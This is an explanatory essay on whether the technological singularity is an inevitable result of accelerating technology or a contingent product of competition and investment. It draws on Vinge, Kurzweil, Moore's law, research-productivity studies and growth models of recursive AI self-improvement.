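# Is the singularity a natural result of technological progress or a contingent product of market competition?

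## What the singularity means and what the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most who expect it think it will come through artificial intelligence (AI), because once machines can design better machines, each generation could arrive sooner than the one before. Some writers hold that technology speeds up by its own nature, while others hold that firms and states speed it up because none of them can risk falling behind. Writers also disagree about whether people could prevent the singularity, delay it or change the form it takes.

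### Where the word comes from

The idea of the singularity is older than the term. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015) recounts how the British writer Samuel Butler, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), imagined machines that evolve much as animals do, and a people who reject advanced technology because it might outgrow them. The American historian Henry Adams tried to put a date on the process. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he started in 1904 with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it, and later extended the law to human thought. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

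The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", a point after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, although later authors often attribute it to von Neumann. In this passage, Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or explain why progress accelerates. Just before it, he quotes a different worry of von Neumann's, that "the interests of humanity may change" and scientific curiosity may cease.

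The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. He doesn't mention rivalry between firms or states in this argument, or specify how much better each new machine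 would be or how long it would take to build.

The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of it in print. According to Fisher and Severini, that piece already presented the singularity as inevitable and dismissed the technical route to it as unimportant. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) added an argument from human competition. He also named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that reach it themselves, large networks that reach it together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered superhuman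 intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he suspected that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and in a Q&A about the book he gave the date of the singularity as 2045. He regards acceleration as inherent in both biological and technological evolution, and calls this the law of accelerating returns.

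### Three senses of the word

Authors thus use "singularity" to mean different things. Fisher and Severini cite a survey that found nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Distinguishing three senses is enough to keep the argument clear.

**Unpredictability.** A singularity in this sense is a point past which people can no longer foresee events. Vinge wrote of a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see past, though he believes we can still reason to some extent about what lies beyond it. Unpredictability depends on the forecaster as much as on the technology. People can fail to foresee change at a moderate pace, yet predict very fast change that follows a smooth curve.

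**Self-improving machines.** This is Good's sense, and the one behind most current discussion. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build or improve their successors, with or without human help. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid growth in capability that might result. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately uses the first term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off. Recursive self-improvement can therefore occur without an intelligence explosion.

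**A mathematical asymptote.** In a mathematical model, a singularity is a finite date at which some quantity goes to infinity. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, since a quantity that doubles every year is finite at every date. But if each doubling took half as long as the last (two years, then one year, then six months), infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers who use such models generally assume that some limit would take effect before that date.

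Kurzweil predicts a singularity in the sense of unpredictability but denies one in the sense of an asymptote. He states that growth rates will "still be finite" and will only look vertical to unenhanced human beings. Evidence for one sense is not automatically evidence for another. A century of exponentially cheaper computing does not imply an asymptote, and a model with an asymptote does not establish that people will lose control. People who ask whether the singularity is natural or contingent usually mean it in the broad sense of change too fast to foresee or control, with self-improving machines as the most likely cause.

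As of late 2026 the singularity is still hypothetical, although Adams's date of 2025 has passed. AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments on them, but Ord calls the examples of such automation so far minor and treats an explosion as a possible result under certain conditions.

### Two questions in one

Whether the singularity is "a natural result of technological progress" or "a contingent product of market competition" involves two separate questions, what would cause it and how inevitable it would be. Either cause could make the singularity inevitable or leave it contingent.

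One question is what makes technology accelerate. One answer is that each tool makes the next one easier to build, regardless of who owns it or what they want it for. The other is that firms and states fund each new advance because they compete. A firm that doesn't automate loses customers to one that does, and a state that doesn't arm loses ground to its rivals.

The other question is whether things could go otherwise. An outcome is *inevitable* if it would happen under every realistic set of human choices. It is *contingent* if different realistic choices or institutions would have prevented it or changed when it happened, what form it took or who controlled it. Both definitions are limited to realistic choices because nearly any outcome is avoidable if all of humanity can act as one. But realistic choices must include more than what people already intend to do, or nearly nothing would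 be avoidable.

Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| What drives acceleration? | It could not go otherwise (inevitable) | It could go otherwise (contingent) |
|---|---|---|
| **The internal logic of technology** | Kurzweil: every evolutionary process accelerates, and technology is one | Ord comes closest: a feedback loop in AI research might explode, and rules might restrict it |
| **Competition** | Vinge: whoever holds back only lets someone else get there first | Directed technical change: prices, market size and policy decide which inventions firms pursue |

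The wording of the question leaves out the lower left cell, in which competition makes the singularity inevitable. Vinge called the singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of the possibilities inherent in technology. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the advance merely ensures that others obtain it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and lived in fear of it. He also argued that building safety rules into a machine would make it less able if the rules were strict enough to be safe, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted version.

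Whether Vinge is right depends on the evidence, but his position is coherent, which is enough to show that a singularity driven by competition need not be contingent. To conclude that it is contingent, we would also have to assume that people could realistically end the competition, restrain it or redirect it. The economic theory of directed technical change supports such an assumption for technology in general. A tax, a subsidy or a change in prices can alter what firms try to invent, even if they compete as hard as ever.

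The entailment also fails in the upper row. Ord studies a feedback loop that would speed itself up, and lists restrictions that governments or companies could place on it, such as monthly limits on capability gains, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. He does not examine whether these restrictions would hold or contrast the logic of technology with competition, so his place in the table is approximate.

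Kurzweil's position is also more mixed than it looks. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that every point on his growth curves "represents an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he listed changing market conditions among the things that sustain innovation. *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation*, published by the libertarian outlet Mises Wire, quotes a stronger line from the same essay, that stopping the progression would require people "to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". A 2005 review in TCS Daily quotes his later book as calling the law "fundamentally an economic theory". Taken literally, these remarks make the acceleration depend on market capitalism. Kurzweil can still call it a law because he does not expect anyone to abolish capitalism, which brings him closer to Vinge than their different terms suggest.

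Contingency is also distinct from uncertainty. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom regards a technological transformation of humanity as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Nobody chooses whether superintelligence is feasible. A person can be unsure whether a singularity is possible and still believe that, if it is possible, no human decision will prevent it. Vinge held this view. He took seriously the chance that computers in 1992 fell ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, in which case the singularity might never come, but he maintained that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

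### Whether, when, in what form, under whose control

"Could it have gone otherwise?" is still too broad a question, because an event can be inevitable in some respects and contingent in others. The question has four parts that need separate answers: whether the singularity happens at all, when it happens, what form it takes, and who controls it.

On 14 February 1876, for example, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a telephone in Washington. On the same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice that Gray was working on such a device.

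- **Whether.** Take Bell away and Gray remains. The telephone did not depend on one man, and very probably someone would have built it.
- **When.** Without Bell the delay would probably have been short, since Gray already had a design on paper. Both men, however, had come to the telephone from the search for a way to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which the telegraph business badly wanted. Had that business been smaller, the date might have moved a good deal further.
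- **In what form.** Most telephone networks grew up around private conversation. In Budapest from 1893 a company used telephone lines to read the news and play music to subscribers, much as radio stations did later. The same invention supported both uses.
- **Under whose control.** Bell received the patent, and the company built on it dominated American telephony until the main patents expired in the 1890s. Gray's claims went to the telegraph company Western Union, which might have held that position instead. In Britain the state-run Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912.

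The answers become less certain down the list, from "very probably yes" to an outcome that depended on a patent office and later on governments. They also depend heavily on which circumstance one imagines changed. Removing an inventor tests whether the inventor mattered, but it leaves the telegraph industry and its rivalries in place. The double filing therefore cannot settle what drove the invention. Two men with the same scientific knowledge might arrive at the same device because that knowledge pointed to it, or because they were chasing the same prize.

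Dividing the question about the singularity into these four parts shows that some opponents agree on more than they seem to. Vinge denied that people can choose whether it comes, but he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and still has the "freedom to establish initial conditions". He wanted more research on linking people with computers as an alternative route, which is a proposal about form. Kurzweil holds that nobody can predict which company or technical design will succeed, but that the overall trend is predictable, just as a gas behaves regularly although its molecules do not. In his view, form is partly open, and so is control, at least as far as it depends on which firm wins. Limits on monthly capability gains, like those Ord mentions, would mainly affect timing.

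Control of the technology may be the most contingent part of the singularity. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Small accidents of timing could then decide who controls the technology, even if its arrival was inevitable.

### Four positions

Most of the views in this debate belong to one of four positions.

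*Acceleration is a natural law.* Technology speeds up because each advance supplies the means for the next, and particular people and firms affect only the details. Kurzweil is the best-known defender of this view.

*Competition makes the singularity unavoidable.* People decide whether to build the technology, but anyone who holds back loses ground to rivals. Vinge argued this in 1993, and the founders of the AI company Mechanize make a related argument in a more recent essay. Fisher and Severini add that people who expect transformative AI feel pressure to build it first, so the prediction may help cause the race it relies on.

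*Institutions make the singularity contingent.* Laws, markets and public priorities determine what people build and how fast, and all of these can change. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier denies that technology creates itself. Part of his case for believing in human agency is that a society does better when its members believe in it, but this doesn't show that the belief is true.

*No singularity is coming, so there is nothing to explain.* The psychologist Steven Pinker sees no reason to expect one and points to earlier forecasts of domed cities and jet packs. Fisher and Severini find the sceptics a mixed group who mainly share a doubt that AI can meet such expectations. Vinge himself wrote that if the sceptics were right, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would level off, and people would be left with very powerful machines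 that never "wake up".

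## Is acceleration a law of nature?

The main argument that technology accelerates by its own nature is the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil set out in his 2001 essay. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still dates the singularity to 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely. A trend can prove that only if its cause would continue whatever people chose to do, so the argument depends largely on what causes the acceleration.

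### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil applies the word "evolution" to any process that uses the products of one stage to make the next. DNA let early organisms record which designs had worked, and engineers design new computers on existing ones. Because the tools keep improving, each stage takes less time. The returns (speed, power, value for money) therefore grow exponentially.

He also adds a second feedback. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself rises. He calls the result double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, but not fast enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time.

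Any single technology eventually reaches a limit, and Kurzweil's law accounts for this. Each *paradigm*, his term for a particular method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one paradigm. When it nears its limit, engineers move to another, and the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Critics compare such growth to rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of methods, which does not run out in the same way. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but does not expect anyone to come near that limit this century.

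Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. They belong to five paradigms, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil has often pointed out that this growth continued through two world wars and the Great Depression.

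The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂W

This gives ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate rise, he brings in N, total spending on computation, which he assumes to grow exponentially as well:

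dW/dt = C₁C₂NW

Now W grows double exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower, but the equation does give what he claims.)

Kurzweil's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the same spending always produces the same percentage growth in knowledge. The second is that spending rises exponentially, though nothing in the model causes it to. If spending were flat, computers would still improve exponentially, but at a constant growth rate. So even in Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate rises because people decide to spend more.

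### Milestones and straight lines

Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to develop, the main steps of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is a projection. A steady doubling every decade adds up to about 15,000 years, and the rest comes from his further assumption that the doubling speeds up.

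A simpler objection to the list of milestones is that nobody has a rule for counting the Cambrian explosion and the World Wide Web as one step each. People also know far more about recent inventions than about those of the last ice age, so almost any list they draw up will thin out towards the past. In the 2005 book Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists that other people had compiled, which show much the same pattern. But those people looked back from roughly the same moment as he did and could easily share the same bias.

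His way of plotting the milestones makes this worse. On his chart, the horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Suppose someone lists three events that happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps after the first two are 900 and 90 years, and if the third gap is 9 years, the points lie on a straight line. Any list whose gaps are roughly proportional to the ages of its events gives a similar result. The line also converges on the date when the author is writing. A scholar who chose events 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 1900 would have drawn the same chart and found that history was accelerating towards 1900.

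Computing is much better evidence, because calculations per second per dollar do not depend on anyone's memory. But it may be a special case. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for technologies whose performance improves exponentially. He found them mainly where engineers gain by making things smaller, as with chips, data storage and DNA sequencing. The top speed of electric motors, the mileage of cars and the hardness of steel did not improve exponentially, and Kelly concedes that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady.

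A real exponential trend is not necessarily a law of nature, because it can end. Kelly gives the example of the US Air Force, which plotted aircraft speed records in 1953 and found that the curve would reach orbital speed within four years, although nobody then knew how to travel that fast and survive. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the curve had suggested, but aircraft did not keep getting faster at that rate. The length of American railway track doubled every decade for about sixty years after 1830, then levelled off at under 400,000 kilometres.

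Kelly answers that Americans kept travelling further by car and by air, so mobility kept growing when railways did not. This is the same argument as Kurzweil's succession of paradigms. It may well be true, but it changes the measure from miles of track to miles travelled. Kelly describes chipmakers changing measures too, from components to transistors and later to transistors per dollar. If defenders of a law may pick a new measure whenever the old one flattens, hardly any evidence could count against the law.

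### Tendencies in matter and energy

Other writers look for the cause of acceleration in physics. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) describes technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, as an evolving organism with its own unconscious needs and tendencies. In the passages collected as *Big Systems*, he argues that the nature of matter and energy gives evolution a direction, which technology inherits. He points out that, gram for gram, less energy flows through the Sun than through a sunflower.

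Kelly thinks we cannot stop new technologies from evolving, but that "the character of each technology is up to us." According to a review in American Scientist, he makes a similar distinction about the light bulb, arguing that the device was inevitable but the details of its form were not. Comparing technology to an organism does little to explain its speed, though. Kelly has a more solid explanation for chips, based on a calculation that the electrical engineer Carver Mead made in the late 1960s. Mead found that the efficiency of a chip rises with the cube of the reduction in size. A smaller transistor is faster and cheaper and uses less power, so engineers hardly have to trade one advantage for another. This physical fact helps explain why chips have improved so much more than cars, but it doesn't apply to technology in general.

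Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technology and AI in particular, makes the bolder claim that acceleration follows from thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", which holds that matter rearranges itself to take in more energy and disperse it as entropy. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this. In his account, life spreads because more organisms disperse more energy, intelligence helps organisms find energy, and firms and states are larger organisms that compete for it. He argues that capitalism directs resources to the ones that use them best, and that the process tends towards what he calls a technocapital singularity. *The predictive power of dissipative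 adaptation* sums up the claim as a principle of thermodynamics that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life.

The physics supports much less than this. Jezos derives his principle from results that include the Crooks relation, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards. This does not imply that the possible future that produces the most entropy will happen. Nor does dispersing energy quickly require intelligence, since a forest fire does it too.

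We also can't infer from a thermodynamic preference how fast anything will happen. At ordinary temperature and pressure, carbon is more stable as graphite than as diamond, but diamonds don't turn to graphite within a human lifetime. Acceleration is a claim about rates, so a thermodynamic preference alone can't establish it. Jezos seems to accept that people can change the rate, since he warns that over-regulation slows progress and says that e/acc should help the process along. In practice he relies on markets and competition to provide the speed, which makes his argument closer to Vinge's than to a claim about physical law.

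### Moore's law and the people who kept it going

Computing remains the best case for a natural law of acceleration, and economists and historians have studied chip density more closely than any other part of it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. Moore's law, as Mead named it, usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

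The steady growth in chip density is awkward for the many historians of technology who reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic. They favor social construction, the view that interests and institutions decide what people build. Ceruzzi (2005) raised this problem in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*. A short post that appears to be by him as well, IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, calls the growth "unnerving" because the repeated upheavals in world politics and American culture from 1960 on didn't affect it. But the writer says he was "being provocative" when he suggested that the emperor of social construction might have no clothes, and that he doesn't believe it.

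People in the industry have tended to explain Moore's law less mysteriously. Moore said that it "is really about economics", and Mead said that it depends on what people believe to be possible. According to The Technium, the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned the forecast into a schedule in the 1990s by publishing a roadmap that told suppliers what performance the next generation of chips would need and by when. Moore remarked that everyone knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the predicted pace, which made the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006) similarly describes companies setting production goals by the law and then taking their output as confirmation of it, though he doubts that the law has been as accurate as its admirers think.

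Governments paid for part of this. In 1987 fourteen American chip companies, alarmed by Japanese competition, founded the research consortium SEMATECH, and in its first years the Pentagon contributed about $100 million annually, roughly half the budget. Grantome's *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, a research project on the institutions behind the curve, found that public expectations about how closely scientists should work with companies and the military were also part of the background to miniaturization. Misa (2019) looks for a middle way between determinism and social construction, arguing that the economic structures of a period favour some technologies over others.

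Kelly does not think that belief and planning are enough to explain exponential growth. Disk storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, before Moore had published anything, and Kurzweil's curve for computing starts decades before the industry had a roadmap. Kelly also argues that if a shared target could produce such growth, solar cells and batteries should have followed the same path. His argument from early dates is good, because a roadmap cannot have caused a trend that is older than the roadmap, although companies were already competing in the earlier period and armies were already buying computers. His solar example is weaker now, because panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s, after governments had subsidized installation on a large scale.

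Kelly's own evidence also shows how much people can change the pace. IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year for 35 years, which suited a company with strong patents and high margins. When smaller rivals began to improve faster, IBM went to 60% a year in about 1990, and by the end of the decade the rate was above 100%. The cost of data transmission in the United States halved every 79 months until about 1993, then every 12 months once companies had laid fibre and the market was open to competition. Moore recalled that chipmakers "changed the slope" by moving from a new generation every three years to one every two to get ahead of their competitors.

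From this Kelly concludes that the direction of Moore's law is inevitable but its slope is not. He expects that if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, it would have discovered the same curve, only more slowly. This concedes a great deal about the singularity, because whether people could keep up with the change depends on its speed, which Kelly leaves open. Over twenty years, a cost that halves every 79 months falls to about an eighth of its original level, while one that halves every 12 months falls to about a millionth.

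### What the curve cost

Kelly assumes that chips would improve exponentially under "constant linear effort". Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption, and the version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 has the same main result. They divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It measures growth by the two-year doubling of chip density, which corresponds to about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, growth stayed at 35% while effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, therefore fell to an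 eighteenth of its 1971 level, from 35% to about 1.9%.

This also partly answers Ceruzzi's puzzle. People can work harder every year to keep a trend line straight, and the line can still look as if nobody influenced it.

How would chips have developed if effort had stayed at its 1971 level? It would be wrong to apply the 1.9%, because productivity fell as chips became denser, and with less effort they would have been less dense. Bloom and colleagues give an equation that allows for this:

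growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

A is chip density, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder, and its estimated value for chips is 0.2. If density and effort both start at 1 in 1971 and effort never changes, the solution is A = (1 + 0.07t)⁵, where t is the number of years since 1971.

| | 1971 | 2014 as it happened | 2014 at constant effort (calculated) |
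|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Productivity per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| Growth of density per year | 35% | 35% | 8.7% |
| Doublings since 1971 | 0 | 21 to 22 | 10 |

If research effort had stayed constant, chip density would have increased about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold. The chips of 2014 would have been about as dense as those of 1991, and the next doubling would have taken around eight years. Density would have kept rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The result doesn't depend much on how research is counted. By Bloom and colleagues' other industry-wide measures, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which gives roughly ten to twelve doublings at constant effort.

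Kurzweil's equation for knowledge has the same form as the growth models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test, in which a given amount of research effort always yields the same growth rate. If research effort, which rose 18-fold after 1971, replaces N in Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate of chip density should also have risen 18-fold, but it didn't rise.

He could reply that new paradigms make up for the exhaustion of old ones. Bloom and colleagues consider this possibility too. If research gets harder within steam power or semiconductors but people keep inventing new fields, research productivity should hold steady across the economy. In the United States it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Their measure of output is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, which is a crude way to count ideas. Still,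 they found declines almost everywhere they looked. One of the few exceptions was research on cotton yields, which became more productive by one of two measures. Nintil mentions a later study that applied the method outside the United States, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence that technological improvement takes more and more research.

The comparison seems unfair. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. Another doubling was thus a far larger step than the first, and there is no reason it should take the same number of researchers. "Harder to find" may therefore be a misleading description. But this doesn't support a law of acceleration, because it implies that we shouldn't expect exponential growth in the first place.

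Kurzweil's better reply is that rising effort is part of the law. Under his second feedback, people put more into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and they did so with chips. Bloom and colleagues explain the increase similarly. Because chips are useful almost everywhere, demand grew fast enough to justify research that was becoming less productive. Physics also matters. Chips have the lowest β in their study, 0.2 against more than 3 for the whole economy, so money spent on chips bought far more improvement than it would have elsewhere. But the extra money still had to come from customers, investors and governments, and whether they could realistically have withheld it depends on competition and institutions.

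### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers are still improving their chips, but density no longer doubles every two years. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, says its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometre predecessor. Designers partly compensate by joining pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's H100 processor, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece, while Blackwell, its main AI processor in 2025, has 208 billion on two. Blackwell therefore has 2.6 times as many transistors in total, but only 1.3 times as many per piece. Nvidia says Rubin, its processor for 2026, has 336 billion, also on two large pieces.

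In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to replace them. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in many layers, but processors are still silicon and mostly flat. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines implies that by 2025 the computing power a dollar buys should double in less than eleven months. Transistor counts, a different measure, are rising far more slowly.

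A factory for the most advanced chips cost one or two billion dollars in the mid-1990s, while TSMC put the cost of its first three in Arizona at more than $65 billion. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make such chips. The industry stopped publishing its old roadmap in 2016, but public funding has returned, with the US government promising TSMC up to $6.6 billion for the Arizona factories.

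## What growth equations leave to nature and what they leave to investment

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

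The curve was a hyperbola, in which population N is inversely proportional to the time left before a final date t*:

N = K / (t* − t)

N therefore doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were about three billion people and 67 years to go. The curve then gives six billion people in 1993 (the actual figure was about 5.6 billion), twelve billion in 2010 (about 7.0 billion) and 24 billion in 2018 (about 7.7 billion). The forecast was still close thirty years after its publication, but by 2018 it was about three times the actual population.

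### How more people led to more people

The economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have followed such a curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Once someone has had an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger population produces more ideas for all its members. In a poor farming economy, better technology mostly feeds more people instead of making each person richer. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population keeps pace with technology, then the growth rate of population is itself proportional to population:

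(dN/dt) / N = cN, so dN/dt = cN²

The solution is von Foerster's hyperbola, N = 1 / (c(t* − t)). Ord reports that Kremer found roughly this relation over the last million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people later had denser populations and more advanced technology, as his model predicts.

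The loop broke when better technology stopped leading to faster population growth. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, and the average fell from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. It slowed because families changed what they did with the gains from technology, not because the world ran out of land or ideas. Two thousand years of population figures had shown no sign of this change.

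### Jones's equation with machines as the researchers

AI might restore the loop, because a company can copy a trained model far faster than people can raise and educate a child. To study this, Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant for their productivity, and β is again how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. With λ set to 1, this is the equation Bloom and colleagues applied to chips.

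Ord then follows recent economic work in letting AI systems do all the research. A now stands for efficiency, meaning how much research labour a unit of computing power (compute) provides. If C is the amount of compute, the total labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now affects progress in two ways. It supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, and it uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. Ord calls the whole exponent r, the returns exponent:

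r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", since the machines become more numerous or faster but no cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The date of the asymptote follows in a few steps. Write k for δC^λ, so that dA/dt = kA^r. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA / (kA^r). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives a finite total if r is above 1:

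t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

### Two invented cases

The numbers in this part are illustrations, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In both cases A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

In the first case, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.5. The asymptote comes after 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. Halving the compute multiplies k by 0.5^0.75, or about 0.59, and delays the asymptote to about 6.7 years. In the second case, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5 and there is no asymptote.

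| Efficiency A after | r = 1.5, full compute | r = 1.5, half the compute | r = 0.5, full compute | r = 0.5, half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 16 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 years | asymptote | 6.1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 6 years | – | 86 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. After three years, the explosive case with half the compute has barely overtaken the non-explosive case with the full amount.

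In the second case, efficiency (A) keeps rising if investors stop adding compute (C), but its growth rate falls towards zero. For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, C^0.5 must rise as fast as A^0.5, so in the long run efficiency grows exactly as fast as compute.

λ and β are mostly technical facts. Nobody can choose how hard the remaining problems are, although λ depends partly on how people organize research, since rival companies that keep their results secret will repeat one another's work. Compute is an economic choice. Somebody has to pay for the chips and the electricity, and could decide not to.

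Whether nature or investment governs the outcome depends on r. If r is below 1, investment determines whether fast growth continues. If r is above 1, any constant amount of compute eventually leads to the asymptote, and investment only determines when. With a sixteenth of the compute, the first case would still reach its asymptote, but it would take 32 years instead of four, and much could change in the extra time.

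Even with r above 1, the equation produces an asymptote only if people keep the machines running. In the first case, A reaches infinity only once k, added up over the years, comes to 2. If people cut research compute by more than about 28% every year, the sum would never reach 2. That would be a severe policy, and whether it is realistic depends on governments and rival firms rather than on the exponents.

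### When investment is part of the loop

So far C has been a number that someone sets from outside. But better AI also attracts customers and investors, who pay for more compute. Suppose that compute rises in proportion to A^s. Substituting this into the equation turns the exponent into

1 + λ(1 + s) − β

In the second invented case, this equals 0.5 + 0.5s, which is above 1 if s is above 1, meaning that investors more than double the compute each time efficiency doubles. Growth would then be explosive, even though the technology would not produce explosive growth by itself. The exponent s describes how people respond to a profitable technology, and it could change, as birth rates did.

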